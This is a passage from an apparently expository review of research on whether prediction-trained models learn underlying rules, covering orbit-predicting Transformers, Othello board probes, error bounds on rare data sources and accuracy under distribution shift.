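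A Transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next position from 20 billion tokens of these records. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (an R² above 0.9999). A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. But the Transformer did much better than repeating the last position, which gave an average squared error about 6,000 times as large.

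### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the Transformer had learned Newton's mechanics by looking at how it learned something new. They started from the no-free-lunch theorem. A learner with little data has to extrapolate, and how it does so reveals which rules it favours. Someone who knows mechanics would extrapolate from the state of the solar system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities of its bodies.

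Their test, the inductive bias probe, is easiest to follow in a simpler world that they also studied, where a counter moves along a row of five squares. The model sees only the moves. From the first square, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to the second square, so they end in the same state. The probe has five steps:

1. Give each square a label of 0 or 1 at random, and label 100 sequences of moves by the square where they end.
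2. Train a copy of the model further on these 100 examples, a step known as fine-tuning.
3. Have the copy label new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of random labels, starting from the original model each time.
5. Check how often pairs of sequences get the same label.

A model that extrapolates by state should give two sequences the same label whenever they end on the same square, whatever the labels happen to be. Sequences that end on different squares should often get different labels. Vafa and colleagues compute one score for each requirement:

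- respecting state: E[ same label | same state ]
- distinguishing state: 1 − E[ same label | different states ]

They rescale both scores so that an uninformative model gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. A model that gives every input the label 0 does perfectly on the first score but fails the second.

On the row of five squares, an LSTM scored 0.78 for respecting state and 0.92 for distinguishing it, while a Transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. Both networks' top predictions were always legal moves, so predicting legal moves didn't guarantee that a network would use the counter's position when it learned a new task.

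For orbits, the labels are numbers computed from the state, so the probe measures how close two outputs are instead of whether they match. Vafa and colleagues compared the Transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the Transformer extrapolated based on the state, it would give similar outputs wherever the oracle did. But it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar states.

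### A different law of gravity for each sample

Vafa and colleagues also tested force directly by fine-tuning the Transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the Transformer had to predict only the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five samples. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance or the mass of the star. When they replaced the Transformer with a simple method that looked up the two most similar true states, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

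They conclude that the Transformer behaves as if it builds a new law for each sample. That may overstate how orderly its errors were. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If m₁ is a planet's mass in solar masses, the formula above is practically constant at 0.54, and the search may have found no pattern in that sample. Either way, the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

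A version with only two bodies of similar mass did no better, and the search returned a force that shrinks exponentially with distance. Vafa and colleagues also gave three commercial models from 2025 the force at 10 of 450 points and asked for the rest. The models' answers were mostly poor. But they weren't told that the numbers were forces, and they had gone through post-training, so the results are weak evidence about prediction training.

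In an interview for MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the team was asking only whether models had made the leap to understanding so far, not whether they could. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* concluded more broadly from the orbit results that AI models "can predict; they have not yet learned to explain". Those results come from one network design and one kind of data, so they give limited support to a claim about AI models in general.

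### The board inside an Othello model

Earlier work on the board game Othello had suggested the opposite. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and these then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a Transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It saw only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. After training, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. When they trained it without any games that began with one particular opening move, the illegal-move rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not just memorised games.

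They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to identify some fact from a network's internal activity, here whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they probed an untrained network. They also edited the activity so that the probe classified one square as a different colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, which shows that it was using this information.

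Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activity, had failed, with errors above 20%. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported 99.6% accuracy from a linear probe after changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". The network had represented the pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later found the board layout in seven language models, with accuracy of up to 99%.

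Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello by giving each board a random label. A Transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing between states, while one not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game therefore made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same.

The Transformer was worse at distinguishing different boards when they had the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 on those pairs compared with 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board. It often misplaced some discs but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. They suggest that the network often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

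The training objective helps explain this. In random games, the loss on the next move depends only on which moves are legal, and the network can use the full list of moves played so far again at the next turn. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed something similar in their network, which from about the middle of the game often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board.

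These findings are compatible. The classifiers show that a network's activity encodes the state of the board and that the network uses this information to predict moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on the same information when it learns another task, which is closer to testing whether it represents the board in a form it can reuse.

Random labels are a harsh test of this. Even a network that represented the board perfectly might give similar boards the same label, which would lower its score for distinguishing them. Vafa and colleagues themselves got better results on more natural tasks. When they fine-tuned Transformers to judge which colour had more discs, one already trained to predict Othello moves was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for one starting from scratch. Predicting moves had taught the network something about the board that it could reuse.

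### Coordinates as 7,000 unrelated tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the Transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released and traced its failure partly to its tokens, which stand for numbered bins of position. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but each starts training as its own random list of numbers. The network has to learn from the data that these two bins are closer to each other than to bin 12, and it has to learn the rest of the map of space the same way.

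The network had learned only a rough map from tokens to coordinates. The best linear readout of a coordinate from its token had an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. The force in Newton's law depends on distance, so a poor map makes it hard to compute. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store a better map in a form that a linear readout can't recover.

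They measured how the map improves with training in a simpler problem, predicting points on a wave. With V bins and D training tokens, the error in the map was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using an eighth as many bins reduces the error about sixteenfold, but wider bins make the positions less precise.

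The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, and it worked worse. Liu and colleagues explain that a network predicting a whole orbit builds on its own earlier predictions, so small errors accumulate until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Bins limit this accumulation by restricting the network to a fixed set of positions.

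Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to the input positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target. This teaches the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, models using ordinary numbers predicted better than models using bins for every amount of data they tried. Without noise, models using bins could still predict better when there was a lot of data, which fits what Vafa and colleagues had seen.

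### Two positions or a hundred

Better coordinates still didn't produce a precise representation of force. Liu and colleagues had to change the context length, the number of past positions the network can use, to get one.

Newton's mechanics needs only two positions if the star's pull is known. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(before) − GM Δt² r(now)/|r(now)|³,

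where M is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 and Δt to 0.2, so for a planet at distance 1, the pull moves the next position by 0.04 towards the star. A network with a hundred past positions can do something else: fit an ellipse through them and continue along it.

They used linear probes to see which quantities the networks encoded:

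| Quantity | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network encoded Newton's force almost perfectly when its context held two positions, and it encoded Kepler's ellipse when the context held a hundred. As the context lengthened between those two sizes, the encoding shifted steadily from the force to the ellipse.

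All these networks were trained only to predict the next position, on the same kind of orbits, and none was shown a force or an ellipse. The context length determined which rule they encoded. Li and Webb had found that varied data mattered more than architecture for abstract patterns, but here a design choice made the difference while the data stayed the same. As with Yang and colleagues' recursive models, limiting the information available to the network ruled out the alternative.

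The networks with longer contexts also predicted better, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. With only two positions, an error in either one distorts the estimate of the planet's velocity, whereas a fit to a hundred positions averages out such errors. A developer who chose between these networks by prediction error would therefore have picked the one with the less general law.

This counts against the view that better prediction leads to the right rules, but it doesn't refute it. For a single planet and a star of known mass, the ellipse is also a correct rule. The planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, so perfect versions of the two methods would make identical predictions. Prediction error could favour only the method that the network carried out more accurately.

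#### How much of Newton's law?

People who already knew Newton's mechanics chose to give the network two positions. The choice also worked because every star in Liu and colleagues' simulations had the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the star's mass ranged from half to five times the Sun's, and the network had to infer it from the orbits. Two positions are enough to calculate where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but calculating how strongly the star pulls on it takes at least a third, which shows how the path bends. The two-position network therefore can't solve the original problem as it stands. Liu and colleagues also used a single time step, while the original data mixed two.

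They also acknowledge that a linear probe can only be trained to find a quantity researchers already know about, and they could look for force because Newton had described it. They did not edit the force inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed, the way Li and colleagues had edited the Othello board. The probes therefore show that force is easy to read from the network's activity, but not that the network uses it to predict orbits.

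*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict simulated orbits recovered another of Kepler's laws, under which a planet four times as far from its star takes eight times as long to go round. The frequencies in the model's internal activity scaled as distance to the power of −1.4991, close to the law's exact value of −1.5. This result has the same limitation, because the researchers again knew which law to check for.

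Liu and colleagues speculate that a model must learn the mechanism to handle situations radically unlike its training data. They didn't test this, but one could do so by giving a planet a sudden push. A few steps later, a network that sees only the last two positions would have only positions on the new path and might predict it correctly, while one that sees the last hundred would still be fitting an ellipse mostly to positions from the old orbit. Both would probably fail if the star's mass doubled, because training didn't require either to learn how the pull depends on mass.

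In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Ziming Liu argues that "world models are not unique". People can predict a ball's flight without solving Newton's equations, and many different models may do equally well when the only task is predicting orbits. He suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones where fitting a simple curve fails. He also suggests restricting some parts of a Transformer to recent inputs, but advises against a strict limit on context because tasks such as generating video need a longer memory.

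### Did fine-tuning erase the force?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, offer a different explanation for Vafa and colleagues' result. They argue that the Transformer had encoded the force, but that fine-tuning destroyed this encoding before anyone measured it.

They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, adding only a linear readout of the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91. A linear readout taken directly from the input positions had a correlation of only 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to recover. When they fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.05.

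Internò and colleagues blame the narrow data used for fine-tuning, in which every star had the same mass. They found that fine-tuning made the planets' speed and distance harder to read from the network's activity, while mass stayed as easy to read. They think fine-tuning replaced the network's general knowledge with a shortcut that suited the narrow data.

This shows that a failure after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the knowledge was never there. But several things weaken the claim that the Transformer had learned Newton's law:

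- A correlation of 0.91 accounts for at most 83% of the variation in force, well below what Liu and colleagues got with two positions.
- When Internò and colleagues searched for a formula that matched their readout, the best one was 0.1/r² plus a complicated leftover term. The 1/r² part includes neither mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies it by both. Simpler candidates didn't contain 1/r² at all.
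- The readout was unreliable for some real planets. Its correlation with the force on Venus was only about 0.4, and its estimates for Uranus were off by about 70%.

The narrow data also can't explain everything, because the predictions still didn't follow Newton's law in Vafa and colleagues' test with 10,000 solar systems, where the masses of the stars varied. If a small amount of further training can erase what a network has learned about force, the network hasn't stored it in a form that helps it learn related tasks, which is close to what the inductive bias probe was designed to detect.

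### Better forecasts and better physics

Building more structure into a network can make the law easier to find. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits. That network represented the bodies and the forces between them, and its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion, so it only had to learn how the force depends on distance and mass. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts this network with the generic Transformer and concludes that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence".

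Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried smaller additions in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 bins and a Transformer of about 109 million parameters, but used only 100,000 orbits. One version was also trained to output each planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along a real orbit. Another predicted positions relative to the star. A third added a component that computes with the distances and relative motions between bodies.

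Each network saw 32 steps of an orbit and predicted the next 128. The table gives averages over three training runs, and lower is better in both columns. The second column measures how far the predicted orbits departed from constant angular momentum.

| Network | Squared error in position | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Also learned angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
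| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions and pairwise component | 0.06 | 0.61 |

All three additions improved the predictions, although the standard Transformer's results varied enormously between runs. The networks were trained on the same orbits, but the one that predicted positions most accurately wasn't the one that kept angular momentum closest to constant. Adding the pairwise component on top of relative positions cut the position error by more than two-thirds but increased the drift in angular momentum.

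Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test, fine-tuning each network on 25 examples per orbit. They scored the predicted directions from 1 for exactly right to 0 for a right angle to the true force. The standard Transformer averaged 0.34. The best network, which used relative positions and was also trained to predict how its own internal activity would change, averaged 0.54. Under Newton's law, the force always points straight at the star, so even this network's predictions were far from the law. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. The direction of the force doesn't depend on the star's mass, so these scores don't show whether either network had learned how mass affects the force's strength. The figures also come from a single training run of each network.

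## How a small average error can become a large error in rare cases

The near-perfect score of Vafa and colleagues' orbit Transformer is an average, so the model could still do badly on kinds of data that make up a tiny share of the total. Li and Teng derive a form of brittleness from this fact alone, without appealing to causes or shortcuts. Their argument applies even when the right predictions have the lowest loss, as long as training stops slightly short of them.

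An exact mixture predictor can adapt to any source in its training data, with a total error of order log(1/w) on a source of weight w. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that training on random programs leads to such a predictor, assuming that the network can represent it and that training finds it. Li and Teng study what happens if training only gets close to this predictor.

Let η (eta) be the model's average excess loss on a whole sequence, in bits. A source of weight w supplies a share w of the sequences, so wasting B bits on each of its sequences adds only about wB to the average. An average excess of η therefore leaves room for an excess of roughly η/w on one source. Li and Teng prove that the model's total squared error on that source is at most

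1.1 × (log(1/w) + η/w).

The first term comes from having to work out which source the text comes from, and it applies to the exact mixture too. The second comes from imperfect training. Suppose η is 0.01 bits and the source supplies one sequence in 2^20, or about one in a million. Leaving the constant aside, the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500. But averaged over all sources by weight, imperfect training adds at most 0.69η, or about 0.007, to the squared error. A developer who measured only the average would see almost no difference from the exact mixture.

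### A predictor that fails after one string

Li and Teng prove that no better bound is possible by constructing a predictor whose error is as large as the bound allows. Its errors come after an opening that the chosen source always produces but that almost never appears in the rest of the data.

Suppose there are 2^20 equally common sources, one for each string of 20 binary digits, and each source outputs its string followed by zeros forever. The exact mixture can only guess each of the first 20 digits, with a squared error of 0.5 per guess and 10 in total. After that, it predicts every zero with certainty.

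We can now change the predictor only after one chosen string, so that it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,485 digits. Each changed prediction adds 1 bit of loss, but only one sequence in 2^20 reaches that string, so the average excess loss is 10,485/2^20, just under 0.01 bits. On the chosen source, the total squared error rises from 10 to about 5,250, even though the correct prediction is 0 every time. Averaged over all the sources, the increase is only 0.005.

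For Solomonoff's universal mixture, Li and Teng find infinitely many sources on which a predictor can make large errors while its average error stays small. Each source outputs a long string that no short program can print, and then zeros. Hardly any other source of comparable weight begins with that string, so errors after it barely affect the average. Their predictor is a modified version of one that no computer can run. However, Suwandi (2026) proves in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that computable predictors can fail just as badly on sequences of a suitable length.

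Suwandi's analysis also shows where in a text such errors can occur. The possible magnification at any point is the probability of the text so far under the source, divided by its probability under the whole mixture. In the example, this is 1 at the first digit, 1,024 after ten digits and about a million after all twenty. A model can't do much worse on a rare source until there is enough text to identify the source, because until then the same predictions are also tested on text from the common sources.

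If the model predicts the results of actions, rare actions can make the problem worse. Suppose a task makes up a thousandth of the training data, and the training agent takes a certain action in only a thousandth of cases. Once the context shows which task it is, errors about that action may count for only a millionth of the average loss. An agent that plans with this model may then choose the action because the model overestimates how well it will turn out.

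### When a rare source becomes common

Such errors do little harm while the source stays rare. They appear as brittleness when the mix of sources changes, even if every source behaves exactly as before. Li and Teng consider shifts that multiply the weight of each source by at most C. Compared with the ideal predictor for the new mix, the model's extra squared error per sequence is at most

0.69 × (√(log C) + √(Cη))².

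This is of order log C + Cη. With η still at 0.01, it gives these limits:

| Largest increase in any source's weight (C) | log C | Cη | Limit on extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| 2^20 | 20 | 10,486 | 7,900 |

For factors up to about 1,000, most of the limit comes from log C, which would remain even if training were perfect. Above that, most of it comes from imperfect training. A source with no weight in training has no finite C, so the theorem sets no limit on the error there. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) attributes a model's predictions on inputs from such a source to its architecture, since the loss doesn't determine them.

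The theorem also suggests a remedy. If developers give an important family of sources a share λ of the training data, the error on that family is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. With a share of 1%, the two terms are 6.6 and 1, assuming that training on the new mix still reaches an excess loss of 0.01 bits.

Another proposal is to train the model to minimise the average squared loss per sequence, which makes a very bad sequence count for much more. Li and Teng show that this replaces the term η/w with its square root, although η now measures the excess in squared loss and may be larger.

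### How small is 0.01 bits?

An excess of 0.01 bits over a whole sequence is far smaller than an excess of 0.01 bits per token, which gives an η of 10 on a text of 1,000 tokens. For the one-in-a-million source, the bound is then above 10 million, but no predictor's squared error on 1,000 tokens can exceed 2,000. At that level of excess loss, the bound is useful only for sources that make up more than about half a percent of the data. Developers also can't measure η directly, because the measured loss includes the unknown entropy of the text.

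Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, study a learner that repeatedly picks a rule whose total description is close to the shortest. If the description may exceed the shortest by a fixed number of bits, the learner's total squared error stays finite, provided that the rule's own length counts in full. If it may exceed the shortest by a fixed percentage, the allowed excess grows with the data, and the total error can be infinite. After a million bits of data, a tolerance of 1% allows 10,000 wasted bits, so the learner can keep picking a rule that wastes 0.005 bits on each symbol indefinitely.

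### Do trained networks fail on rare sources?

Li and Teng's bound is tight, meaning that some predictor makes errors this large, but training won't necessarily produce such a predictor. In the example of the strings and zeros, a network would have to learn to predict zeros after a million strings with one exception, which is harder than learning the general rule. When rare and common sources share a rule, training on the common ones should also reduce errors on the rare ones. Large errors on a rare source are more likely when predicting it requires something the model can't learn from the rest of the data.

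Experiments with invented biographies support this. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed short biographies of 320,000 people with ordinary web text and tested whether models could complete sentences about each person's birthplace, employer and so on. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text, and started to improve only above 30%. At 20%, each person accounted for less than a millionth of the text.

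When biographies made up 20% of the training text, the model's recall stayed near zero even after Gu and colleagues trained it on 16 times as much text, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times. Larger models did learn the biographies, with recall rising abruptly above a certain size. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because a small model lowers its average loss more by learning patterns in web text than by memorising facts about individual people. When they removed a random part of the biographies, so that the remaining ones appeared more often, the models memorised more biographies in total.

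Most of this work concerned facts, which have to be stored one by one. But the same kind of threshold appeared when models had to learn a rule for calculating the slope of a line through two points. Li and Teng also cite research on distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one. In that research, average performance improved while performance on rare classes got worse.

Other results are more favourable to prediction training. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure how often a model gives an answer far less probability than the data source does. In a graph-reasoning task, these severe underestimates sometimes became more common even while the average excess loss was still falling. But they prove that prediction training can reduce severe underestimates faster than it reduces the average excess loss. As sequences got longer, the average excess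 loss grew in proportion to length, but severe underestimates became no more common. A large η therefore doesn't necessarily mean large errors in rare cases.

### Four explanations of brittleness

The rarity of some cases is a fourth possible explanation for brittleness. Earlier sections gave three others: two rules may have the same loss, a wrong rule may have a lower loss than the intended one, or the architecture may be unsuitable for the rule. These explanations imply different results when developers change the data but keep the model the same.

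| Why the model fails | More data of the same kind | More variety | More of the failing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cases were rare | Errors fall slowly, or stop falling if the model is too small | Little help, and possible harm if it leaves less practice on the rare cases | Errors fall as the share of these cases rises |
| Two rules had the same loss | No reliable change, and runs may differ widely | Helps if it makes the shortcut fail or takes more bits to describe | A small number may be enough, and related cases improve too |
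| A wrong rule had a lower loss | No change, or stronger reliance on the wrong rule | Helps if it makes the wrong rule less reliable | Little change until there are enough to remove the wrong rule's advantage |
| The architecture was unsuitable | Failures stay where they were | Little change | These cases improve, but the model still fails just beyond them |

The last column separates cases where two rules have the same loss from cases where the wrong rule has a lower loss. For the stars and moons, a single exception breaks the tie between the shape and position rules. One exception isn't enough for Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does (85% against 75%). Suppose developers add images like those in the test. A predictor with the lowest possible loss would keep using colour, and be right on only 10% of the test images,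 until the added images made up about 13% of the training data. Just above that share, it would use the digit and be right on 75%.

Ties and rarity are harder to separate, because adding a few failing cases turns a tie into a case of rarity. The first two columns are more useful for separating them. Moisio and colleagues tested phrases like "the pizza in the oven", which never appeared as subjects in training, and changed the amount and the variety of the training data separately. Adding 60% more sentences of the existing kinds left accuracy at about 2%. Adding other kinds of noun phrase, such as "a dog eating a bone" and "a small mouse that walked", raised it in steps to 69%, and adding two invented constructions raised it to 92%.

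The failing cases were still absent from the training data and the architecture was the same throughout, so neither rarity nor an unsuitable architecture explains the improvement. A tie between two rules does explain it. The original sentences fit the rule that such phrases belong only in objects as well as they fit the rule that any noun phrase can go in either place. The variety also had to be relevant, since new verb tenses, which don't affect noun phrases, made no clear difference.

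In a second task, Moisio and colleagues found the harm listed under "rarity" in the table. After training on many other verbs, models used a familiar verb in new commands with 93% accuracy. When the training data also included 90 more ways of building verb phrases but stayed about the same size, each construction had fewer examples, and accuracy fell to 76%.

For image classifiers too, the variety of training data can matter more than the amount. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to identify two features of an image, such as a digit and its colour. In one experiment, each feature had three values, and each value appeared with only one value of the other feature, so either feature was enough to identify both. Even with four times as many images, accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on new combinations. In other experiments,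 networks trained on more than three-quarters of the possible combinations were over 90% accurate on the rest in most datasets. These figures somewhat overstate the networks' accuracy, because Uselis and colleagues used the test results to choose the best version of each network.

Large differences between otherwise identical runs are another sign that two rules fit the training data equally well. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses training strings of brackets that fit both a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a nesting rule, which requires proper nesting. On new strings with equal numbers but wrong nesting, a model that learned the nesting rule scores 100%, and one that learned the counting rule scores 0%.

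The most direct way to test whether an architecture is unsuitable is to train a different one on the same data. Uselis and colleagues replaced their standard image network with a Transformer, which did no better on new combinations. But in Mészáros and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages, changing the architecture clearly showed that it mattered.

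## How models trained on large datasets perform under measured shifts

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put a misleading pattern in the data themselves. When a hospital changes how it stains its slides, or someone mounts a wildlife camera in another valley, nobody knows in advance which rules will stop working. To study such shifts, researchers collect test data from a new place, time or source and compare a model's accuracy there with its accuracy on ordinary test data. The most thorough studies use image classifiers trained only to predict labels or captions, so post-training can't explain their results.

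### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour lookup and random forests to convolutional networks and Transformers. For each shift, they took many models trained on the same source and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted test data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. They converted each accuracy to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line for many of the shifts. The table shows how well a line fitted, where an R² of 1 would mean that ordinary accuracy completely determines shifted accuracy.

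| Training data | Shifted test data | Number of models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | New pictures collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same categories from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | New photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
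| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also trained models on random samples of 1% to 80% of the images in CIFAR-10. With less data, accuracy fell on both test sets, but the models stayed on the same line. Changing the length of training also moved them along the line.

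Accuracy on the new data rose reliably with accuracy on the original data. It would have stalled or fallen if models had gained accuracy mainly by relying more on shortcuts that fail in the new data. So the errors on these shifts probably don't arise mainly because a wrong rule has a lower loss than the intended one. The models still aren't robust, since most lose accuracy on the new data, and training on more data from the original source doesn't lift them above the trend line between the two accuracies.

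Part of the drop in accuracy comes from fitting one data source closely. ImageNet covers CIFAR-10's categories, so models trained on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10's pictures without training on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues found that the gap between the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets was smaller for these models but didn't disappear. The new pictures therefore also seem to be harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both sets.

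### Why very different models share a line

It is odd that a random forest and a Transformer should lose accuracy according to the same formula. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of how this could happen. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points, centred at μ and −μ in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies the spread of the clouds by γ, and moves their centres some distance in a random direction. For a classifier that draws a flat boundary between the classes without knowing that direction,

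Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to the bell-curve scale. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, classifiers that were 90%, 95% and 99% accurate drop to about 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8%.

The random direction has little effect because, in a space with many dimensions, it is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction a given classifier uses. Its effect shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The remaining effect comes from the classes moving closer together relative to their spread, which hurts every classifier in the same way.

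The derivation requires the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned. If someone chooses the direction of the shift based on the classifiers, the line can disappear. A shift that breaks a shortcut is of this kind, since it changes the feature that some models depend on. In this theory, a straight line is a sign that the new images are harder in general. It doesn't show that the models would still perform well if a shortcut stopped working.

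### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions, including Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals in which the model has to detect tumours. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained when they averaged over ten training runs of each model, but shrank when they made large random changes to the training images.

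We would expect such a spread if two rules had the same loss. On slides from the old hospitals, a rule about tissue does as well as one that also relies on the stain. Random alterations make the stain less reliable, which helps training favor the rule about tissue.

In other data, models with higher ordinary accuracy have lower accuracy under shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) that this can happen outside constructed examples. They point out that researchers who choose models by ordinary accuracy, as many do, will then discard the ones that do best under shift. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of natural, correctly labelled pictures on which the accuracy of many standard models fell by about 20 percentage points as their accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%.

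Mistakes in the training labels may be one reason why models with higher ordinary accuracy sometimes do worse on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this pattern on a version of the coloured digits when some training labels were wrong and the networks trained until they fitted even those. Without wrong labels, or when training stopped early, accuracy on the ordinary and shifted digits rose together. They also found the inverse relationship in satellite images.

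#### Failures hidden by the average

Average accuracy on shifted data can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on 90 of 100 shifted images and the wrong answer on the other 10, while the intended rule, imperfectly learned, is right on 75% of both groups. The shortcut has the higher overall accuracy, 90% to 75%, even though the intended rule does much better on those 10 images.

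Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and used an algorithm to pick shifted examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. The table gives the largest group they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or below between ordinary and shifted accuracy.

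| Shifted data | Examples in the group | All shifted examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 55,000 | 71,433 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 | 52,823 | 47% |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 60,000 | 146,722 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs from another collection | 800 | 2,656 | 30% |
| Animals at a new wildlife camera | 1,500 | 6,122 | 25% |
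| Sketches, after training on other styles | 250 | 3,929 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 among patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs. Models that did better overall tended to do worse on these patients.

A search for bad cases tends to find some, so the controls matter. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using one set of models and measured the correlation on others. The result held when the two sets had entirely different architectures. Randomly chosen groups of the same size kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected groups aren't simply the hardest images.

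Differences in labelling could explain some of the effect. If the new hospital applied the label "no finding" more readily than the old ones, a model that had learned the old usage better would disagree with more of the new labels. This disagreement would reflect a concept shift and would not be evidence of a shortcut. For many of these datasets, nobody knows what the hidden groups have in common.

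Salaudeen and colleagues tested large vision-language models without training them on these datasets and found positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the same groups. The researchers do not interpret this as robustness, because the models may have seen the public datasets in training, or both halves of each dataset may have been equally unfamiliar to them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested large vision-language models on questions where a misleading feature suggests the wrong answer, and the best scored 37.9%. This score measures how badly such features can mislead the models, but not how often users will encounter them.

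### CLIP and effective robustness

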